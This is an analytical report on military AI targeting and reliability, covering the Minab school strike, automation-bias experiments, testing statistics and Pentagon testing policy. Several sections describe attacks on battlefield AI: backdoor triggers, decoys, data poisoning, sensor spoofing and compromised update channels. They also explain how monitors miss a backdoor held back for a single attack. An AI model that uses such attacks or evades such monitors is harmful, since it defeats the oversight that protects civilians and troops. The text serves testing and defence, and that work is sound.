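Within two weeks of the strike, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had taken the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labeled the school as part of the base. The newspaper also reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, three years after the fence went up, and should have shown the fence. Old imagery would then be only part of the explanation, because catching the error also required reviewers to notice the fence and ask whether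 the label still applied.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets. According to The New Arab, the sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

There is also a formal but optional check called target vetting, in which specialists test the intelligence behind a target. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

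In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It described the school as "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database went beyond mere negligence. The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

### Whether to blame people or software

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, suggests possible targets, and helps staff rank them and choose munitions. Anthropic's Claude model summarises documents for it. With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign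 Policy In Focus, attributes almost all of 13,500 American strikes to Maven.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed humans for the strike, although those numbers gave reason to suspect the software. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said in interviews that the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff select in advance. It probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, which military lawyers also examine. At that time the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

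People would also have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

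This argument is right about where the error began, because the wrong label was older than Maven's use in the war. It is less convincing about what AI would have done. A program that searched the web might have found the school, but one that only ranked entries in MIDB would have repeated the mistake. Albergotti also wrote in March, before CNN reported on the ignored warnings and before Bloomberg reported in October that the nearly finished investigation blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". The quoted phrase comes from Crust News, a small site openly hostile to the Trump administration.

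Without the investigation's report, it is hard to know what "overreliance" means. Staff may have accepted a ranked list of targets because it came from capable software, or they may have assumed that the platform had already checked its data. Either would fit CNN's account, since people can trust a program's list and still dismiss its warnings.

The other reading is that automation made an old kind of error deadlier by speeding up strikes. Suppose one entry in 200 misses a change as serious as the one at Minab. A force that strikes 100 targets per campaign will make such a mistake about once every two campaigns, while one that strikes 1,000 will make about five per campaign at the same error rate. If the second force has no more reviewers than the first, each target gets a tenth of the attention, so the error rate may rise too.

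Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target and that mistakes would follow. That worry is reasonable for the war as a whole but explains less about Minab, because the military had about ten years to correct the entry, and a Revolutionary Guard base might have been a first-day target in a slower campaign too. On the evidence so far, people caused the error and then failed to catch it. Maven may have made an unchecked entry more likely to lead to a strike.

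Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm from American strikes in Somalia, and reported that harm rose after the AI was introduced. More strikes or different targets could also explain the rise, so these findings do not settle whether the software reduced or increased harm.

### The Chinese ship

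In a second case, people caught the error in time. Earlier in 2026, American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report wrongly indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

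Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo and had misidentified the material. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and other accounts call this an AI error, but it was also a failure of human review, because the analyst was the chatbot's first human reviewer and passed the false identification on. It then went into an intelligence report, where readers may have had no easy way to tell which statements came from a source and which from a chatbot.

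Mehta (2026) also reports, in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, that other officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. Human review therefore worked, but only after enough people had believed the false claim to set an operation in motion.

Several differences may explain why review succeeded here and failed at Minab. The ship was one target, while the school was one of more than a thousand that day. Boarding a Chinese vessel could cause a crisis with a nuclear power, which gives officials a strong reason to recheck the evidence, and preparing to board gives them time to do it. The claim about the cargo was also new and surprising, whereas the entry for the school had been in the database for years and looked like thousands of others.

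These two cases, like the public lists of AI accidents, cannot show how often reviewers fail, because few people outside the military would have heard about a strike on an empty warehouse that resulted from an outdated record. A better estimate of how people respond to wrong advice has to come from experiments, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

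Automation bias can lead to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, where they follow the machine's advice even though other information contradicts it. The analyst who accepted the chatbot's answer seems to have made a commission error. Minab is harder to classify because the reported warnings came from the software.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on national-security decisions, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft in pictures. After answering, participants in the test groups saw a recommendation supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded and measured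 each participant's knowledge and experience of AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers worse by giving them confidence in the software before they understand its faults. Participants also responded to the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser sounded. However, they were members of the public with nothing at stake, so trained analysts might behave differently.

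In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss an automated aid's errors. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an aid that was usually right, and the researchers told these students that the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, while students without it missed the same events 3 per cent of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges showed the correct reading.

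Experienced airline pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The simulator gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal, and all 21 pilots who received the warning shut the engine down. Most later remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there. Such false memories would make an official inquiry harder, because a reviewer may sincerely report having checked when they had not.

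Reading medical scans is closer to an image analyst's job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what the researchers called an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
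|---|---|---|
| Little | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Moderate | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Extensive | 82 per cent | 46 per cent |

Experience made almost no difference when the software's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the most experienced group read more than twice as many scans correctly as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong. An army that tested its reviewers only on cases the software got right would miss this difference between the groups.

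Adding a second reviewer may not help much. In another simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as individuals did. A second reviewer who sees the same advice can make the same mistake, and may also assume that the first has checked.

These findings weaken but do not refute the claim that a human reviewer protects against bad data. Even the least experienced radiologists rejected some wrong suggestions, and a reviewer who catches one error in five still prevents some harm. The studies also gave participants wrong advice far more often than good software would, though that should have made participants more suspicious.

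People can also make mistakes without trusting a machine. The agreement that misled Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan was mostly between people. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The ship's combat system had recorded it climbing, so more trust in the computer would have helped. A reviewer therefore needs a way to check whether the machine is right in a particular case, because neither general trust nor general suspicion can establish that.

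### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers can work in parallel, so people could check targets even at one strike every 86 seconds, the average rate on the first day of the war. If each of 1,000 targets needs half an hour, the work takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. The US military could easily find 63 people, but finding ones with the right training may be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people for it by 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

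Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check an independent source. Suppose ten of the 1,000 entries are dangerously out of date, and a reviewer with fresh information notices half of them. One reviewer would leave five errors, and a second, working separately, would reduce that to two or three. But if reviewers only reread the database entry, all ten errors remain, however many reviewers there are. This may be why several reviews of the building in Minab missed the error. A current satellite image, the analyst's 2019 note or an ordinary web map could each have contradicted the label.

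Some targeting experts therefore want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could add a false school to one, but the comparison is still useful because a false school would only prompt a closer look.

Independent checks matter just as much for a chatbot's answers. If an analyst asks the same chatbot whether it is sure, the second answer comes from the same model and often the same documents. Checking the claim about the ship's cargo required the underlying intelligence or another source, such as shipping records.

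A reviewer who finds an error must be able to stop the operation. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, officials could proceed without dealing with the warnings. Software could block a target until someone attaches a recent image or a commander accepts responsibility by name. But if it flags too many targets, staff will soon learn to dismiss the flags, and a busy officer may justify that as expedient. For example, if the system flags 300 of 1,000 targets for old data and only three of those have changed in a way that matters, 99 per cent of the flags reveal no important change.

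Responsibility can make people check more carefully. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. After the strike on the school, Military Times reported, members of Congress asked the Pentagon, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" A system that records who checked which source, and when, would make that question easy to answer.

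Armed forces also need to check what happened after a strike. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up the error. Lewis thinks examining the result matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. This check seems to have gone badly after Minab. According to Crust News, CNN reported in July that officials had not ordered the standard intelligence review, although The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes the review as delayed. Either way, the people who maintain the database spent months with less to learn from than they should have had.

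Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. That may be changing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that the company had begun to emphasise civilian protection, though a sales pitch is not evidence that a feature works. The essay in Foreign Policy In Focus goes further and proposes a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. The rule could not have saved the school, but it might prevent a second strike based on the same kind of record.

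### The cost of checking

Supporters of faster targeting reply that review adds friction because it takes people and time, and that an enemy who skips it can act first. If a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes and a weapon needs 20 minutes to reach it, the launcher can escape during a 15-minute review. Its missiles may then kill people whom a faster strike would have saved.

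Reviewers also hold up strikes that should go ahead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are bad. If reviewers catch eight of them but wrongly hold up 3 per cent of the other 990, they delay about 30 legitimate strikes to prevent eight mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the mistakes and the delays would do. Preventing even one strike on a school would justify delaying 30 strikes on warehouses, but it might not justify delaying 30 strikes on launchers that are about to fire.

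The reply is stronger for moving targets than for buildings. The base in Minab had been there for more than ten years, and staff could have checked it before the war, when a delay would not have affected combat. The case for hitting many fixed targets at once on the first day, before the enemy can disperse, is a reason to finish the review earlier. Speed also achieved less than its advocates had hoped. By July, CENTCOM's commander was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", and in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

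Another check would probably have risked little with the ship, too, because a cargo vessel moves slowly and a navy can follow it while someone looks for a second source. The operators who fired on the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, too little time to seek new information. For a decision that fast, the useful review has to happen beforehand, when people set the criteria and check the records that the weapon will use.

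## Whether testing, redundancy and fast updates restore reliability

Before deploying a weapon, armed forces can test it under field conditions, give it several kinds of sensor and record where its data came from. Once it is in use, they can watch for unfamiliar inputs, make it stop safely when something looks wrong, and retrain it. These measures work best against faults that stay the same from day to day. An enemy who looks for situations the testers left out is harder to guard against, and the Pentagon's current response is to update its systems faster.

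### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon fails on a fraction *p* of its missions, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which means that a weapon with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the weapon's failure rate is below the bound.

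| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Time at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent | Half a day |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 150 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01 per cent | More than four years |

The first row applies to the TFL-1 guidance module, which scored ten hits in ten early launches. The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30 per cent there, which differs from the figure in the row because the shortcut is rough for small numbers. If one trial fails, testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support a failure rate of "under 1 per cent".

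Autonomous weapons that strike the wrong object in only 0.1 per cent of attacks may still not be reliable enough. At the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, they would make about one wrong strike a day.

The cost of testing depends on the weapon. Destroying 3,000 drones at $500 each would cost $1.5 million, and testers could spend less by flying without explosives and reusing many of the drones. Firing 3,000 missiles at $1 million each would cost $3 billion, which no army will spend on a test. Simulation is much cheaper, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for it whenever feasible, but a simulated battlefield contains only the conditions its programmers thought to include.

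The trials must also be independent, and flights on the same range in the same week are not. Suppose a unit flies 30 times at each of ten sites, and the system has a hidden fault that depends entirely on the site, such as a camera error triggered by one kind of soil. The 300 flights then count as only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 to 26 per cent.

### When the enemy changes the conditions

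A test measures the average failure rate across the conditions in the test. Suppose a weapon has passed 3,000 clean trials and really does fail only 0.1 per cent of the time. The enemy then brings in a decoy that appears on one mission in ten and fools the weapon half the time. The new failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1 per cent + 0.1 × 50 per cent ≈ 5.1 per cent,

about 50 times the rate the trials supported. The trials were sound, and the bound still holds for missions without the decoy. But none of the 3,000 included the decoy, so together they are no evidence about it. Snow can also make a test out of date, though snow doesn't choose the day when it will do the most damage.

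Backdoors are especially hard to test for. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, concludes that testing against every possible trigger is intractable. Twenty shapes, ten colours and ten positions on a vehicle already make 2,000 combinations, and an enemy can use a shape that isn't on the testers' list. The report therefore advises the Air Force to rely first on ordinary cybersecurity to keep attackers away from the data and the model, and to have red teams, which play the enemy and look for weaknesses, work closely with the testers.

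The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers can meet that standard for countermeasures they know about or can guess, but to find others they need people who are good at inventing new ones.

### DARPA's red team

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is building such a group through a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). According to the programme page, *SABER*, researchers have tested adversarial patches, data poisoning and model theft mostly under well-controlled conditions, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

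Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the surroundings, sensors, data links and the pipeline that feeds them. SABER's red team will combine physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*.

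The plan has four stages over about two years. The team will prepare for four months, run exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles for nine months, repeat the exercises against drones, and then write up its methods. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about each system, as RAND did with its small image classifier.

DARPA appears to have published no results yet because the contracts are recent. BAE Systems received its two-year SABER contract, worth up to $3.9 million, in February 2026, according to the contracts database HigherGov. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. If preparation began in February, the ground exercises would last until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until about the end of 2027.

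By then the software may be very different, since a model replaced every 30 days would go through about 24 versions in two years. An attack that works on one version might fail on the next. SABER's tools and trained people should stay useful longer than any particular result.

### Combining several sensors

Sensor fusion combines different kinds of sensor so that one can catch another's errors. For instance, a painted outline of a bomber may fool an ordinary camera, but a thermal camera would detect no warm engines. Suppose each sensor finds 90 per cent of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of other objects, and that their errors are independent.

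| Rule for accepting a target | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 90 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Both of two sensors agree | 81 per cent | 0.25 per cent |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 99 per cent | 9.75 per cent |
| Any two of three sensors agree | 97 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

With two sensors, engineers must choose which kind of error to reduce. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to a twentieth, but it also makes it easier for the enemy to hide, because blinding either sensor stops the weapon from detecting anything. A third sensor reduces both kinds of error, and if the enemy blinds one, the weapon still performs as well as the two-sensor version that requires agreement.

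The best evidence from war is the Storm Shadow missile's resistance to jamming in Ukraine, but that concerns navigation. There is little evidence on target recognition, though DARPA's SABER programme may supply some. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, and DARPA answered that the red team must consider effects on several sensors. The bidder described the ground vehicle as carrying colour cameras and lidar, and the drone as carrying colour and thermal cameras.

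Redundancy also relies on the weak assumption that sensors fail independently. Thick smoke can hide a vehicle from several sensors at once, and a decoy with a heater inside can fool both visible-light and thermal cameras. Disagreement between sensors is a useful warning, as contradictory reports were for Clausewitz's commander, but a drone can investigate it only if there is time to look again.

Extra sensors also add expense, weight and power consumption. If a thermal camera raises the price of a drone from $500 to $750, the same budget buys a third fewer drones, so each one has to hit its target 50% more often to achieve the same number of hits. The added expense of a second navigation system is reasonable for a cruise missile, but whether a second camera is worthwhile on a disposable drone depends on how often the first one fails.

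### Records of where data came from

Good records can make poisoning easier to find and undo, though they cannot prevent it. For each picture, a developer can record who took it, when and with which sensor, and who labelled it. Software can also compute a short fingerprint of each file. If anyone later alters even one pixel, a new fingerprint will not match the original.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 training pictures and learns that intruders had access to one labelling contractor for six months. If the developer has records of who labelled each picture and when, it can remove the 4,000 that the contractor handled in that time and retrain on the other 96 per cent. Otherwise, all 100,000 are suspect. Such records therefore reduce the harm from a rumour of tampering as well as from actual tampering.

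A file's fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the file since it was registered, but not that the picture is of what it seems to be. This is a serious gap, because a picture of a decoy that fooled both the photographer and the labeller would still pass the check. Dates are more useful for the kind of error made at Minab. If the target entry had displayed the date of its last verified image, reviewers who looked at it could at least have seen how old their information was.

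The directive requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit, but there seem to be no public measurements of how many poisoned pictures such audits catch. Wider data sharing also makes it harder to control who handles the data. In January 2026 Hegseth told the armed services to list their data in shared catalogues within 30 days and gave officials seven days to justify refusing a request from the department's AI office. The catalogues could make it easier to trace a picture's history, but they also give more people a way to reach the picture.

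### Noticing trouble and stopping safely

A monitor is a separate program that checks whether the inputs still resemble the training data or whether the model still performs as it used to. The National Academies committee found that AI models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar data by themselves. It recommended building monitors and testing whether they react when a simulated backdoor attack makes the model fail.

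Slow changes, such as the committee's example of dirt building up on a sensor, are harder to notice than sudden ones. Suppose accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week and the monitor raises an alarm after a fall of three points. If the monitor compares each week with the week before, it will never raise the alarm, even though accuracy will have fallen ten points after 20 weeks. If it compares each week with the original tests, it will raise the alarm in week six. Both methods require somebody to supply the right answers, which is difficult when the drone explodes on reaching its target.

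A monitor that detects a decline only after several failures is also poor protection against a backdoor the enemy saves for one large attack, because the attack may be over before enough failures have been recorded.

When software detects a problem, it needs a safe response. The directive calls for it to end the engagement or ask an operator, but a drone with no radio link can only end the engagement. This rule works well when satellite navigation is lost, because the software can tell that the signal has gone and can calculate how far its position estimate may have drifted. With the accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier, the drift reaches 50 metres after 100 seconds. A drone near a protected site could break off at that point unless it had fixed its position some other way. The rule fails against spoofing, because the false signals give the software no reason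 to break off.

It may also be unclear when a weapon should stop. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

Stopping also carries risks. An enemy who learns what makes a drone abort an attack will try to trigger it, for example by making the drone's sensors disagree. An army can usually accept that risk with an attack drone, since the result is a wasted drone. For a battery defending a city against missiles, holding fire may be more dangerous than firing.

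### The argument for speed

Engineers who rely on retraining expect the enemy to keep adapting. When a new trick appears, they collect and label examples of it, train the model further and send the new version to the weapons. In RAND's radar simulation, retraining restored almost all the performance lost to the reflectors.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made speed official policy in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Pentagon's new name. The strategy states that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It requires officials to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. It also calls for feedback from operators within days and for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

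One passage orders the removal of "blockers" and lists test and evaluation alongside contracting and hiring. This could mean obstacles that delay testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing rules are among the obstacles. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

There is a serious argument that fast updates can restore reliability. Suppose the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 60 days, each one cuts a drone's hit rate from 70 per cent to 30, and engineers need ten days to retrain the model.

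| Policy | Days at 30 per cent | Days at 70 per cent | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 60 | 0 | 30 per cent |
| Retrain, then test for 15 days | 25 | 35 | 53 per cent |
| Retrain and release at once | 10 | 50 | 63 per cent |

The delay from testing lowers the hit rate by ten percentage points in this example. Suppose some updates contain a fault that makes every drone miss until the next update, and that testing would catch every such fault. Releasing updates untested would still produce more hits unless more than about one in six had such a fault. The Patriot correction that reached Dhahran a day too late is also evidence for releasing updates quickly.

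However, the calculation includes only hits and misses. If a faulty update makes drones attack friendly trucks, extra hits elsewhere do not simply cancel the harm. The strategy requires metrics for speed of deployment, usage, effect on missions and the "objectivity" of models. It does not list a failure rate, though "effect on missions" could be read to include one.

The 30-day rule also concerns a different kind of software from the drone's, namely large commercial models such as those that summarise intelligence reports. Testers can run such a model on 3,000 stored cases in a few hours, so 30 days leaves time for extensive testing. But stored cases come from past conditions, and staff who have learned where the old model goes wrong have to start again with the new one.

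A compromise is to send each update to a few units first. If a new version makes every drone miss, this will be clear within the first ten flights. But a unit would need roughly 1,400 flights with each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 30 to 35 per cent. Staged release is therefore good protection against the most serious failures, and it delays full release by a few days.

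### What an update can carry

A system that sends software updates to every weapon can spread a mistake as quickly as a correction. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attack was involved, and the fault reached so many machines because the update system worked as intended.

Even an error-free update can make a system less reliable. The National Academies committee pointed out that new sensor software can change the data the sensor produces. If an update improves the contrast of a camera's pictures, a model trained on the old pictures may do worse, even though the camera software and the model each pass their own tests.

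An enemy may also attack through the update channel. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network software from the company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the intruders had got into the process that built the software. A signature is good evidence of who sent an update, but it doesn't guarantee that the sender's computers were clean. An enemy could also attack through the retraining data, as the National Academies committee warned.

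A supplier who can improve a weapon remotely can also weaken it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security requires contracts to prohibit suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. That might deter a supplier, but it would not stop an attacker who had broken into the supplier's systems.

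### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Fast updates have to be tested quickly, and the Pentagon now has fewer people to do it. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that its authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and said the office's redundant functions slowed the delivery of weapons.

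GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery, to 45 civilian posts by January 2026. The office's list of programmes to oversee shrank from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. That works out at about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the shorter list does not mean that 92 weapons lost their independent check.

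GAO found that the changes had streamlined some work but had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes or unfamiliar subjects, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Losing colleagues may have influenced their views, but they know the work first-hand. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one field where expertise ran short, and testers need that expertise to judge weapons that an enemy will try to jam and spoof. The testing office is also one of SABER's partners.

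The office is least likely to oversee weapons that are fielded quickly. In February it oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster buying routes, according to a GAO finding cited in a letter from members of Congress published in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The directive still requires the armed services to test autonomous weapons bought by any route, but a service that wants a weapon soon has less reason than an outsider to examine its faults closely.

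Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. According to the letter, its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. The signatories oppose the cuts, but it is easy to check whether the reports are online.

Some testing was too slow even before the cuts. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier and test in repeated small steps. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five, but it had carried out none of them by August, according to the letter. Early, repeated testing is probably the best way to reconcile speed with reliability, but it takes testers' time throughout a weapon's development.

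### The revision of Directive 3000.09

Trump's June memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum requires annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No revised text appears to have been published by early December. The latest public version dates from January 2023, so how any revision addresses failure and testing remains unknown.

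The 2023 text already provides for frequent updates. Before fielding, testers must show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Any change made after the main operational tests must be tested to confirm that it has not damaged critical safety features. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. The deputy secretary can waive these senior reviews when there is an urgent military need.

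The directive and the January strategy are most likely to conflict over the meaning of "substantially." If every update to counter a new decoy needs three signatures, the enemy will have changed decoys before the last one is obtained. But if no single update counts as substantial, a unit may, after 20 small updates, be using a version of the weapon that no senior official has approved. A revision could set a limit on total change since the last approval, or allow officials to approve the update process along with the weapon.

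Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worries that the revision will weaken testing. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding or compressed tests. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, is less worried, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have that incentive because they suffer when weapons fail, but it is weaker for failures that nobody can see in advance, which testing is supposed to find.

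Liang reports that a defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would write the directive's review process and testing standards into law, so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion. The Senate bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To calculate failure rates from those records, the Pentagon would also have to count the uses that went well.
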